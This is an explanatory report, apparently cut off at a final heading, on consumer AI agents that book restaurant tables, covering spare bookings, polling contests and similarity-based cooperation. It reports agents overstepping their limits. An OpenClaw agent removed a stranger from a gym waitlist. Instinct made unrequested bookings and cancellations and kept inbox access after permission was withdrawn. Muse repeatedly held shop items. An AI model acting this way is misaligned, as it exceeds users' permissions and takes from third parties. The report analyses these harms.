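# Cooperation failures among AI agents that act for individuals: restaurant bookings, third parties and social norms

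## How AI agents book tables, and who else is affected

An AI *agent* is a program that takes actions for a person, such as booking, cancelling, buying or telephoning, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives advice. The person it acts for is its *user* (economists say "principal"). By late 2026 several large companies offered such agents to the general public, and booking a restaurant table had become one of their standard examples. A *third party* is anyone other than the user who is affected by the agent's action. When an agent books a table, the restaurant has to keep it free, someone on the staff may have to answer the phone, and another diner will find the table taken.

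### One request, three routes

When a user types "a table for two on Friday, around eight", an agent can book it through an official link to a booking platform, through the public website, or by telephone. The restaurant learns different things about the diner in each case.

A *connector* is an official link through which a company opens its service to an agent on agreed terms. OpenAI's ChatGPT has connectors to the booking platforms OpenTable and Resy and to the review site Yelp. According to Resy, a user of its connector sees a list of restaurants with live table times, picks a time, enters contact details and confirms with Resy without leaving the chat. The platform then receives the user's name, phone number and email address, along with the party size and any special request, such as a vegan menu, according to *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026). The restaurant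 gets about the same information as it would from someone using the platform's own app. It does not learn whether the diner also holds a table at another restaurant, but ordinary booking forms don't collect that information either.

A user can book a table through ChatGPT with one sentence, but must go back to OpenTable, Resy or Yelp to change or cancel the booking. Komando warns readers not to skip dinner assuming that the chat will cancel for them. ChatGPT also has no payment step, so it can't book prepaid dinners. Anthropic's assistant Claude shows available tables and then, by Resy's account, sends the user to Resy's site or app to finish. Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026. According to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*, Muse can message users who link an OpenTable account about a table they might like and book it on one click,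 so the idea of going out need not come from the user.

An agent can book through a restaurant's public website without an agreement with anyone. Muse has its own computer and browser in Meta's cloud, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it opening pages, filling out forms and using stored logins without access to the passwords. For the Friday table, it would load the restaurant's booking page, read the free times, enter the user's details and submit the form. The staff would see an ordinary online booking, with nothing on the form to show that software filled it in. Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions", and Meta's examples are sending an email and making a purchase. A free reservation is neither, so it is unclear whether Muse would check with the user before making one.

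Booking platforms can detect automation more easily than restaurant staff because they can monitor traffic, and Resy blocks the bots it detects. Staff have had to rely on cruder signs. A manager at Double Chicken Please, a New York bar, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) about email addresses made of jumbled letters and numbers, and accounts that had booked prime weekend slots for weeks on end. These signs point to resellers, who book under invented identities. They don't help staff spot an agent working for a real diner, because the agent gives the diner's real name and email address.

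The website route also permits *polling*, or checking a booking page repeatedly until a table comes free. Earlier reservation bots could do this ten or even a hundred times a second, day and night, according to a New Yorker description quoted in The Week's *It's not your imagination*. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, which is the main requirement for polling, but Meta's launch statement gives no figure for how often Muse may revisit a page.

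Many restaurants still take bookings only by telephone. An agent with a synthetic voice can call them, talk to whoever answers and report back to the user. The number the restaurant sees depends on the product. Google's Call for Me dials from the user's own number, and the user can follow a live transcript and take over the call, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*. If a user connects Muse to the calling service Bland without paying for a dedicated number, Muse calls from a shared number that cannot send texts. A restaurant that wants to check later whether the party is still coming would need to ask for another number during the call.

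Staff also cannot be sure whether a caller is a person or an AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a booking call from a very realistic voice and learned it was an AI only by asking. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, found that Meta was testing the use of call-centre workers to place some of Muse's calls, but could not establish how often this happened. Restaurants may also use software to answer the phone. At an event in early 2025 that Fortune (2025) covered, OpenTable's technology chief described voice AI that answers booking calls, with employees standing by. When one program calls another, nobody has to leave the dining room to answer the phone, but the booking still takes up a table.

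### From Duplex to the agents of 2026

The first AI booking agents used the telephone. In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and a nail salon and carried on a conversation. Pressman (2018) wrote in *Deciding Whether To Fear or Celebrate Google's Mind-Blowing AI Demo* that it sounded "amazingly human". Google had a practical reason for phoning. Shinn (2018) reports in *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said 60% of small businesses had no automated reservation system.

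Much of the worry at the time was about deception, but Natt Garun's essay for The Verge, *The selfishness of Google Duplex*, asked what burden the user's convenience puts on whoever has to take the call. Garun had left the conference and "couldn't stop thinking about the person on the other end of the line" (quoted in Snell, 2018, *On the phone, nobody knows you're a robot*).

Google dealt with the deception by having Duplex introduce itself at the start of each call as the Google Assistant, calling for a client, Scientific American reported. Duplex kept the "umms" and pauses because people tended to hang up on a plainly digital voice. Garun's question was harder to settle with a disclosure, since a receptionist who knows the caller is a machine still spends the same two minutes on the call. For some years this probably did not matter much. In 2019, after Google had extended Duplex to more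 phones, The New York Times tried several bookings and only one went through without a human caller, according to an update to The Takeout's *Google's Human-Sounding, Reservation-Making Robots Are Sometimes Just Humans* (2018).

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since made such callers easy to build. Never Enough's *Never call a restaurant again* describes one that its writer built in ten minutes with Lindy, a service for assembling agents, and now texts with a restaurant, a time and a number of guests. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, so anyone with the skill can run it and change it. Meta modelled its agent Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. The startup Instinct sells an agent with its own phone and computer. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026)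 reports that the company raised $1 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion, four times the valuation reported a month earlier. *Instinct invite* (Neely, 2026) describes an early user's dealings with the agent by text message and email, much like dealings with a person.

Booking companies and search engines also offer AI tools for finding or booking tables. Google's AI search shows live table availability from several platforms at once, and OpenTable has its own concierge, according to City AM's *OpenTable launches AI concierge*. Zest, a smaller company, has a concierge that can join a group chat, weigh everyone's tastes and book a table. It can also draw on two years of a user's dining history, according to Laguilles (2026) in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats*. Muse launched in Britain on 24 November 2026 with OpenTable as a partner, according to Business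 Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

These products differ a good deal in who can use them. The table gives the position in the latest reports before December 2026.

| Product | How it books | Who can use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Connectors to OpenTable, Resy and Yelp | All plans, including free; OpenTable worldwide, Yelp in the US and Canada, Resy in the US | Komando |
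| Claude | Resy connector; the user finishes on Resy | Users seeking US restaurants | Resy |
| Muse, online | OpenTable link; its own browser | Adults in the US and Britain; free within limits | Oman Observer, Business Quarter |
| Muse, by phone | Calls to US businesses | US subscribers paying at least $20 a month | Keverenge |
| Call for Me | Calls from the user's own number | Owners of eligible Google Pixel phones in the US | Keverenge |
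| Grok Bot | Calls to US businesses | Live; no terms reported | Keverenge |
| Instinct | Its own phone and computer | By invitation, as of mid-September | Neely |
| Zest | Text messages and group chats | Launched 12 November | Laguilles |
| OpenClaw | Whatever its operator sets up | Anyone able to run it | Fox Business |

### What an empty table costs, and the rules that keep tables full

A restaurant has a fixed number of seats, and it cannot sell a Friday evening table after Friday has passed. It decides how many cooks and waiters to call in, and how much fish to buy, partly from its bookings. When a party does not show up, the restaurant has already spent most of the money for that staff and food.

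Some invented but plausible numbers show how a few empty tables can wipe out a night's profit. Suppose a restaurant has 20 tables, and each brings in £100 on a Friday, of which £30 goes on ingredients. A full room brings in £2,000, and at a 10% profit margin the owner keeps £200. An empty table loses £100 in sales and saves at most £30, if the food keeps, so it costs the owner at least £70. Three empty tables cost at least £210, which is more than the night's profit. Diners also lose out if they wanted one of those tables but saw on Wednesday that the restaurant was fully booked and ate elsewhere.

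A *no-show* is a booked party that neither comes nor cancels. A *late cancellation* is one made too late for the restaurant to count on refilling the table. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* sets the cutoff at 24 hours, but this is a convention, because a bistro on a busy street may fill a table in ten minutes and a remote restaurant with a tasting menu may need days. A *spare booking* is a reservation that the holder keeps as an option and will probably cancel, such as a second table reserved in case a friend dislikes Thai food. Releasing a Friday evening table on Tuesday does little damage, but releasing it at seven on Friday evening is nearly a no-show.

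Manners mostly prevent all this. Diners are supposed to hold only one table at a time, turn up, cancel early if they can't, and not take someone else's place in a queue or on a waiting list. These are *social norms*, shared rules of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to think everyone should. Platforms enforce some of them by charging no-shows a fee or putting a mark against their accounts. But most reservations are free, and OpenTable has no obvious way to detect that a customer also holds a table through Resy. A free booking is in effect an option that the restaurant gives away, and it can afford to do so only while most people don't abuse it.

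That makes booking a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by taking more, but all are worse off if everyone does. A diner who holds three tables for Friday can choose among them later. If every diner holds three, the town's restaurants look full on Wednesday but are half empty on Friday. To *cooperate* is to show the restraint that benefits everyone if everyone shows it, which here means holding one table. To *defect* is to take the private gain by holding three. Many people are *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate as long as they see enough others doing so. Such a diner cancels promptly while she believes that other diners do, and stops bothering once she hears that everybody double-books.

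### Three kinds of failure

A host who sees an empty table at eight on Friday can't tell from that alone why it is empty. When AI agents are involved, the empty table could have three causes, which call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the agent makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong night or booking when nobody asked. Instinct has made reservations without authorisation and run up a $200 restaurant no-show fee, according to a secondary account, Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). Such mistakes hurt the restaurant, but they usually hurt the user too, so a company that wants to keep its customers has good reason to fix them.

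Service at others' expense is a more uncomfortable problem because the agent is doing its job. A user says, "make sure we have somewhere good on Friday and we'll decide on the day". The agent reserves three excellent tables and cancels two at seven o'clock on Friday. The user is delighted, and there is no fault to report. Unless something restrains it, a more capable agent does this more, finding better tables to hold and never forgetting to cancel the extras before a fee is due.

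Agents can cause cumulative harm even when every user is considerate. Kowalski (2026) notes in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* that Meta's help page allows up to 20 Muse calls a day. If thirty users in one city each had an agent call the same twenty restaurants to compare what they can offer on Friday, the agents would make 600 calls to book 30 tables, even if each was polite, stayed within its limit and booked only one table. Each restaurant would answer 30 calls and gain, on average, one and a half parties. At two minutes a call, that would take an hour of staff time. A developer who tested any one of these agents alone would find nothing wrong with it.

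Some cases are hard to classify. A user who leaves a table empty because they wrongly assumed ChatGPT would cancel it did not mean to take anything from anyone, so the case is closer to error than to selfishness, even though the program worked as designed. Classifying such cases requires the user's instruction and a log of the agent's actions. Muse keeps such a log, which Meta calls a complete audit trail, and shows it to the user. The restaurant knows only that the table was empty and what the booking form recorded.

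## What theory predicts when every diner has an agent

Researchers usually call an AI agent aligned if it does what its user wants. An agent that holds three tables for its user until seven on Friday evening may meet that definition. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that many agents, each faithful to its own user, can together produce a result that is bad even for those users.

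### Faithful agents and bad results

The argument starts from social dilemmas, which Gabriel and colleagues call collective action problems. To an agent that cares only about its user, defecting may look like the rational choice. The law settles some dilemmas. For example, it requires shoppers to pay for what they take, and a developer can build that rule into an agent as a fixed constraint. But many dilemmas have no such rule, and Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could write one in advance for every case. One of their examples is whether to buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that you can see from the street.

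People cooperate in most of these cases because they follow norms and care about their reputations. According to the chapter, agents will give many users a powerful means of pursuing self-interest "without necessarily abiding by the social norms or reputational incentives" that usually restrain people. For example, a diner who would be embarrassed to call a restaurant at seven and cancel for the third time this month can have an agent do it.

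The chapter's restaurant example is about choosing where to eat, not about spare bookings. Rita, who loves Japanese food, is meeting Robert, who prefers Italian, for dinner, and each has an agent that acts on its user's preference. The agents could compare preferences, roll dice, or promise to go to the other place next time. One of them could also book a table a split second before the other and insist on it. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the agents that commit fastest and hardest will be the most successful from their own users' point of view. If Rita's agent wins, Robert misses out on Italian food, but the restaurant still gets two diners who turn up. The closest the chapter comes to spare bookings is a remark about software that buys up tickets for resale.

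Edward Hughes and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the chapter, had already worked on the distinction behind it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that serves that person, from "horizontal" coordination, among several people whose wishes all count. The agent with three tables has done well vertically but badly horizontally, so improving its understanding of what its user wants would not help the restaurant.

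Better information would not necessarily help either. Dafoe and colleagues show why with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players already know everything about the game, so telling them more changes nothing. A conditional commitment would solve the problem, with one player binding itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. But a diner can't see how many tables the next party holds, and she has no practical way to make her own restraint depend on theirs.

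*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The paper presents this as a plausible near-term case with very low stakes and does not report any observed cases.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals. If a couple's two agents each book a table for the same anniversary dinner, that is miscoordination, because the agents had the same goal but got in each other's way. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders don't want, such as pricing programs keeping petrol expensive. The spare bookings count as conflict, in which parties with partly opposed goals, though not necessarily hostile, reach an outcome that all of them could improve on.

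Whether a failure is miscoordination or conflict matters for predicting what better agents will do. A shared calendar would save the couple from double-booking, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating. But they note that conflict may get worse as agents become more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues more bluntly that technical standards can fix miscoordination, but that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards harmful behaviour that gives them an advantage, regardless of their safety training. "Inevitably" is probably too strong, but the argument is a good reason to check whether the behaviour does give them an advantage.

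### What a spare booking pays

An example with invented numbers shows how agents could turn a harmless temptation into a social dilemma. Suppose a spare booking is worth £5 to a diner because it lets her put off choosing between two restaurants. Making and cancelling it herself costs her £6 in time and embarrassment, but an agent can do it for almost nothing. Restaurants respond to spare bookings by raising prices and opening fewer tables to advance booking. This costs every diner, including those who never hold a spare, £8 times the share of diners who do, so everyone loses £2 if a quarter of diners hold spares.

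Suppose a share *s* of diners hold spares. In a large town, one diner's choice barely changes *s*. A diner without a spare gets −8*s*, a diner whose agent holds one gets 5 − 8*s*, and a diner who does the work herself gets 5 − 6 − 8*s*.

| What the diner does | Nobody else holds a spare | Everybody else holds a spare |
|---|---|---|
| Holds no spare | £0 | −£8 |
| Holds a spare, booked by hand | −£1 | −£9 |
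| Holds a spare, booked by an agent | +£5 | −£3 |

Without agents, holding a spare booking leaves a diner £1 worse off whatever others do, so nobody holds one and everyone gets £0. With agents, a spare leaves her £5 better off whatever others do, which game theorists describe by saying that defection *dominates*. Every diner then holds a spare and ends up at −£3. A diner who gives hers up alone falls to −£8, so nobody has a reason to go first.

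Diners always wanted a spare table, but before they had agents, the effort of booking one, valued at £6, outweighed the £5 benefit. Each spare costs the town £8, but in a town of 1,000 diners the holder's share of that is less than a penny.

Real towns would adopt agents gradually. Suppose 40 per cent of diners have agents, all of which hold spares. Their users are £1.80 better off than before agents existed, and everyone else is £3.20 worse off. The users stay better off until 62.5 per cent of diners have agents. For most of the transition, an agent looks like an excellent purchase, and the harm agents do to diners without one gives those diners a good reason to get one too.

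The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the agent removes the embarrassment along with the work. Suppose instead that the whole £6 is embarrassment, that users still feel it when an agent does the booking, and that it shrinks as spares become common, to £6(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of diners who hold one. A spare is then worth having only when 5 is greater than 6(1 − *s*), or when more than one diner in six already holds one. Restraint sustains itself below that share, but above it each new defector makes the next one less embarrassed, until everybody holds spares.

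Gabriel and colleagues worry about this kind of tipping point. They cite models in which a small change in conditions ends cooperation and only a much larger reversal restores it. In the example, a town where a sixth of diners hold spare bookings is at the tipping point. Once every diner holds them, persuading one in ten to stop won't lead the others to follow, because five in six would have to stop before the rest found restraint worthwhile.

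The example also oversimplifies cooperation by allowing only one cooperative outcome, in which nobody holds a spare booking. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied games with several reasonable outcomes that favour different players. They found that learning programs willing to cooperate could still fail to do so if they followed different ideas of fairness. Programs able to switch between norms did better, though at some risk of exploitation. Similarly, two cooperative restaurant agents could still clash over a released table if one gives priority to whoever has waited longest and the other to whoever can arrive soonest.

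### A hundred agents after one table

Agents can defect by polling the booking page as well as by holding too many tables. Suppose 100 agents want the same Friday table, each user values it at £50, and each agent's chance of getting it is proportional to the effort it puts into checking the page. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

If one agent spends *x* pounds and the others together spend *Y*, its expected gain is

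50*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

The agent should keep spending until another penny of effort brings in only a penny of expected gain. That happens when

50*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1.

All the agents are in the same position, so each spends the same amount and *Y* is 99*x*. Putting this into the equation gives *x* = 50 × 99/100² = £0.495. Together the agents spend £49.50 to decide who gets a table worth £50. Each pays 49.5p for a one-in-a-hundred chance worth 50p, so its expected gain is half a penny.

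All 100 agents would be better off if each spent only a penny, since their chances of getting the table would be the same. But this arrangement would not last, because an agent that spent £6 while the other 99 spent a penny each would get the table about 86 times in 100. The total wasted also grows with the number of agents. Two agents would spend £25 between them, and ten would spend £45.

Suppose each check of the booking page costs a hundredth of a penny in computing. Each agent's 49.5p then buys 4,950 checks, and the booking site has to answer 495,000 of them to fill one table. People never did this because checking by hand took too much time. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, leave open whether agents searching on people's behalf might cause enough congestion to erase the gains from cheap search, but in this contest congestion erases nearly all of them.

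So far each user has paid for their agent's effort, but the problem gets worse if someone else pays. Suppose users bear only a tenth of the cost and the booking platform, which has to serve all the pages the agents load, bears the rest. Each agent then treats a pound of effort as if it cost 10p, so it uses ten times as much. Total effort for a £50 table rises to £495, of which the users still pay £49.50 and the platform pays £445.50. As the users' share approaches zero, effort in the model grows without bound, and the agents keep checking until they reach a technical limit.

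A flat subscription has the same effect on the user, who pays nothing extra for another thousand checks. The agent's developer pays for the computing and the platform pays for the traffic it receives, so both have good reason to set limits. Those limits are probably the main thing that would keep real polling far below the model's figures. The waste also depends on the assumption about winning, and would be smaller if extra checks soon stop improving an agent's chances, or slightly larger if the fastest agent always wins.

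*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of trading systems, traces how the main constraint on financial traders moved from information and reasoning on trading floors to speed in high-frequency trading, and then to control over transaction order on blockchains. One of its conclusions is "Whoever controls the queue captures the rent." A booking platform also controls a queue, so it could sell early access to the Friday table. Much of the £50 would then go to the platform instead of into page checks. That would waste less, but diners would be no better off than when their agents were polling.

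### When a company would restrain its agents

A single user gains nothing by restraining their own agent, but a developer decides how agents behave for millions of users. It might notice that its agents are making each other's users worse off.

In the spare-bookings example, let *s* now stand for one developer's share of all diners. If the developer's agents hold spares, each of its users gains £5 from the spare and loses £8*s* from how restaurants respond to those agents, for a net gain of £(5 − 8*s*). Spares held by other companies' agents don't affect the developer's decision, because its users suffer from those either way.

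If the developer serves a fifth of all diners, letting its agents hold spare bookings gains its users £3.40 each. If it serves half, the gain falls to £1. Its users are better off without spares only if it serves more than 62.5 per cent of diners. The town as a whole is better off without them at any share, because every spare costs £8 and brings in £5.

The prediction depends on a company's share of all diners, not its share of the market for agents. If half of all diners use agents and one company makes all of those agents, it has a monopoly but serves only 50 per cent of diners, so it would still let its agents carry on.

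Even a company above the threshold might not be able to stay there. Suppose it serves 80 per cent of diners and forbids spares. Any one user could gain £5 by switching to a rival that allows them. If a quarter of its users switched, the company's share would fall to 60 per cent, and forbidding spares would no longer benefit the users who stayed. Hammond and colleagues list such selection pressures among the factors that make failures more likely. Hadfield and Koh raise a related worry that people who can freely choose their agents' preferences in bargaining might start a "race to the bottom".

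The calculation leaves out everything a developer might care about except its users' gains from booking. A platform could cut off the developer's connector, newspapers could embarrass the developer, or a court could hold it responsible. Any of these risks could make a company with 5 per cent of diners more careful than one with 60 per cent.

### Would agents built on one model cooperate?

Millions of agents may run on the same few models. If they all reason alike, perhaps they don't need a company or a contract to make them cooperate.

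Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself might predict that its opponent will probably make the same choice. If so, the agent should cooperate, because both will then cooperate rather than both defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Philosophers call the general approach evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what else will happen.

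Many decision theorists reject the argument on the grounds that one agent's choice does not affect the other's, so defecting pays £5 more whatever the other does. Even if the evidential side is right, restraint in the booking example still needs a large crowd of copies. Suppose a share *m* of diners use agents that are certain to choose alike. Each of those agents then expects 5 − 8*m* pounds from holding a spare booking and 0 from holding back, so it holds back only if *m* is above 62.5 per cent, the same figure as for the developer. The figure rises if the likeness is imperfect. If one agent's decision to hold a spare makes each of the others only 70 percentage points more likely to hold one, the copies would need to serve about 89 per cent of diners.

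Agents that reason alike can also all make the same mistake at once. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents running on one GPT model a daily choice between two identical roads. The journey took everyone 60 minutes if the agents split evenly, and nearly 100 minutes on a road that carried nearly all the traffic. When the researchers told the agents each day which road had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. When they added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, about 96 per cent of the agents ended up on one road, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes.

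An agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds. When the agents explained their choices, they often mentioned other drivers switching, though these explanations may not show how a model reached its choice. Two other families of models moved in the same direction without getting stuck on one road, and groups of people who received the tip and the warning stayed close to an even split.

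The roads are not a Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent could have helped both itself and the others by switching. In one respect, this makes the result more worrying for restaurants, because diners often need to make *different* choices and spread themselves over several restaurants and hours. If a thousand similar agents all conclude that everyone else will go to the quiet bistro, it may stay empty while their diners queue next door.

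Hadfield and Koh describe a more dependable route to cooperation. In theory, two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once, because each can be written to cooperate only with a program that will do the same. This is the conditional commitment that Dafoe and colleagues wanted. It suits two agents negotiating a contract better than a thousand agents booking tables. The booking agents never meet, their makers keep the code secret, and no one can reliably predict what a language model will do by examining its internals.

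An agent could also ask what would happen if everybody did the same. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli reports that this "universalisation" test has led models to use shared resources more sustainably in experiments. The agent needs no theory about copies of itself to apply it. If everybody held spare bookings, each diner would lose £3, so the agent would hold only one table. Its user would then be £5 worse off than a neighbour whose agent held spare tables, and might switch to an agent like the neighbour's. Tilli cautions that simple games are weak evidence of how agents will behave in real settings, partly because current models' behaviour depends heavily on how a problem is worded.

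### How agents could make booking work better

The case against agents so far leaves out most of their possible benefits. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of many agents interacting. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, discusses those benefits much more fully. It starts from transaction costs, the time and trouble of finding out what is on offer, agreeing terms and making sure that people keep to them. Agents could cut these costs sharply. They can also keep monitoring something long after a person would have given up, and they could make it practical to use market rules that were previously too expensive to run.

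Agents could help a restaurant refill cancelled tables. If an airline moves a diner's Friday flight to a later time, her agent can notice on Thursday morning and cancel dinner at once, whereas she might not have remembered until she was in the taxi. Another diner's agent, which has been watching for a table there, books it within a minute. The restaurant loses nothing, and the second diner, who had expected to eat at home, gets a good dinner.

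The safest prediction is a gain from agents never forgetting bookings, because nobody benefits from a forgotten booking. It is less certain that agents will cancel spare bookings early. An agent can release a spare on Wednesday, but the spare is worth £5 because it lets the user decide late. A user who said "we'll decide on the day" would be annoyed if the agent had already decided.

Faster refilling could remove the dilemma. The £8 in the example is the harm done by spares when restaurants struggle to fill the tables that come back. If agents filled those tables well enough to cut the harm to £2, each diner would still hold a spare for the same selfish reason, but everyone would end up £3 better off instead of £3 worse off. Whenever the harm is below £5, which is what a spare is worth to its holder, diners as a group benefit from everyone holding one.

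Whether agents reduce the number of empty tables depends on how many released tables restaurants can refill. In another invented town, 1,000 parties book for Friday and 40 forget to come, leaving 40 tables empty. Agents end the forgetting, but 300 users now hold a spare booking until the evening. If restaurants refill four out of five released tables, 60 stay empty, which is more than before. If they refill nine out of ten, only 30 do. The break-even refill rate is about 87 per cent.

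An agent can find a willing diner for a cancelled table in seconds, but it can't shorten her trip to the restaurant, and she has to be hungry and without a booking. If most diners hold spare bookings and their agents all release them just before a cancellation fee applies, the tables become available at the same time, when many of the people who might have wanted them already have somewhere to eat. A famous restaurant with a long waiting list would probably still fill its tables, but an ordinary one might not, so the benefits of agents could go to the restaurants that least need help filling tables.

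Whether agents help or harm therefore depends a good deal on when they release tables and whether enough diners are waiting at that hour. It also depends on their defaults. If agents hold one table unless the user asks for more, spare bookings may stay rare because few people think to ask. If they hold three without being asked, to seem helpful, the town could pass the one-in-six tipping point before most users know they have spare bookings.

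The outcome depends just as much on how restaurants respond. In the example, all diners share the cost of spare bookings, so nobody has a reason to stop making them. A restaurant could change that payoff directly by charging whoever holds the spare, for instance by keeping a deposit. Restaurants might also absorb the first few spares by accepting slightly more bookings than they have tables. The early damage would then be smaller than £8 times the share, but it would increase later and more suddenly.

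Nobody has measured the £5, the £6 or the £8, and they can't be derived from theory. Shahidi and colleagues are interested in cheaper transactions, but they still accept that sensible individual decisions to use agents can add up to a poor result, and they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. The most useful figures would be the number of tables agents hold for each dinner their users eat, the hours of notice agents give when they cancel, and the share of released tables that restaurants fill. Laboratory tests of an agent would not produce these figures. Gabriel and colleagues want continuous monitoring of society as a whole, including people who don't use agents, who in this case are the other diners and the restaurant staff.

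## What restaurants, platforms and users reported in 2026

Most of what the public knows about the harm done by booking agents comes from a few news stories published between August and early December 2026. Journalists based these stories on accounts from restaurant owners, users and companies, and other outlets repeated them, sometimes with different details. Hardly any are about the problem theorists expected, in which an agent books several tables for one dinner and cancels the extras.

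### A table at 4 Charles Prime Rib

In August 2026 Resy banned a user whose agent had been looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a restaurant in New York's West Village. The agent searched "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026), which takes the case from a CNN report of 23 September. Jackson describes the user as a rich entrepreneur and thinks most people would need a premium subscription to an AI service to run an agent that searches that often.

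Direct Message News reports a milder version of what is probably the same case. It says that Resy suspended the account only temporarily, after an agent called Instinct flooded the platform with booking attempts. Such attempts are worse for other diners than searches are, because a successful attempt takes a table.

If "hundreds" means 300 checks an hour, the agent checked once every 12 seconds. That is slow for software, since earlier reservation bots that checked ten times a second made 36,000 checks an hour, but no person would keep it up day and night for one dinner. In the hypothetical contest where 100 agents compete for a £50 table, each agent makes 4,950 checks, which would have taken this agent 16.5 hours.

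One such agent probably puts a trivial load on Resy. A thousand of them pursuing the same restaurant would make about 83 checks a second, and their users would have no better chance of a table than if every agent checked once an hour. NBC News has also covered diners' competition with agents for tables, so this user was probably not the only person using one. But in his case, the only clear harm was that he could no longer book through Resy.

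### A waiting list in Melbourne

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while trying to get its user into a class. As Sharma (2026) retells it in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, a man named Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's model Claude to book a popular morning class. The agent booked classes months earlier than the gym normally allowed. It also removed the other person, which Andrew had never asked it to do. Reed (2026), in *Andrew Bird's OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot*, reports that he ended up first on the waiting list.

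Accounts differ on what the other person lost. Sharma describes a place on the waiting list, while the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes a reservation. Losing a reservation would be worse, since a person on the waiting list might never have got into the class. The OECD entry is part of a public database of AI incidents, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated, so it adds little confirmation.

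Bonk (2026) has a more cautious headline, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. That caution seems right, because the coverage appears to come from one ABC report, which seems to rely heavily on Andrew's account. He had little obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing, but he works in the industry and isn't a neutral witness.

The harm was small, but one particular person lost what Andrew gained. Few people would cross a stranger's name off a paper list to move up a place, even with nobody watching. Andrew hadn't told the agent to leave other people's places alone, presumably because he would never have needed to tell a human assistant that.

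### Instinct's unwanted cancellation and charge

One user asked Instinct for the cancellation terms on a flight, and it cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. Another, in Los Angeles, faced a $200 charge because Instinct had booked a restaurant table without his permission. Direct Message News reported both cases from posts on X.

That article describes the $200 as a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in its text. The difference matters to the restaurant, which has some chance of refilling a cancelled table but almost none of refilling one while it still expects the party. Either way, the restaurant may not have lost money. In the Friday-night example, an empty table costs the owner at least £70, which $200 would comfortably cover.

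People who tested Instinct privately in San Francisco complained that it sent emails without their consent and kept accessing their inboxes after they had withdrawn permission, according to OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), another AI-generated summary. The complaints are about email, but they suggest that the Los Angeles booking was part of a wider problem with permissions.

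Direct Message News goes further and calls such failures "the product" rather than edge cases. A handful of anecdotes can't support that claim, because users have more reason to post about an agent that cancels a flight by mistake than about one that books the right table at the right time.

### Ten items on hold at an online shop

The case that most resembles a spare booking comes from The RealReal, a shop for second-hand luxury goods, many of them one of a kind. Customers can reserve an item for 20 minutes. In October 2026 The Verge tested whether Meta's agent Muse could keep renewing those reservations. Muse kept ten items on hold for hours without buying any, and nobody else could buy them, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours*.

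Renewing ten items three times an hour each takes 30 renewals an hour. A person could do that, but they would have to return to the site every two minutes all evening. Muse removed the effort that normally stops people, just as the agent in the spare-bookings example removes the £6 of trouble.

The test shows that an agent sold to the public could do this, but not that any customer has asked for it. Holding a handbag is also less harmful than holding a table, because once the hold ends, the shop can sell the bag the next morning for the same price. A restaurant that gets a table back at eight on Friday may have only half an hour to fill it.

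### Cancellations and fee disputes in New York

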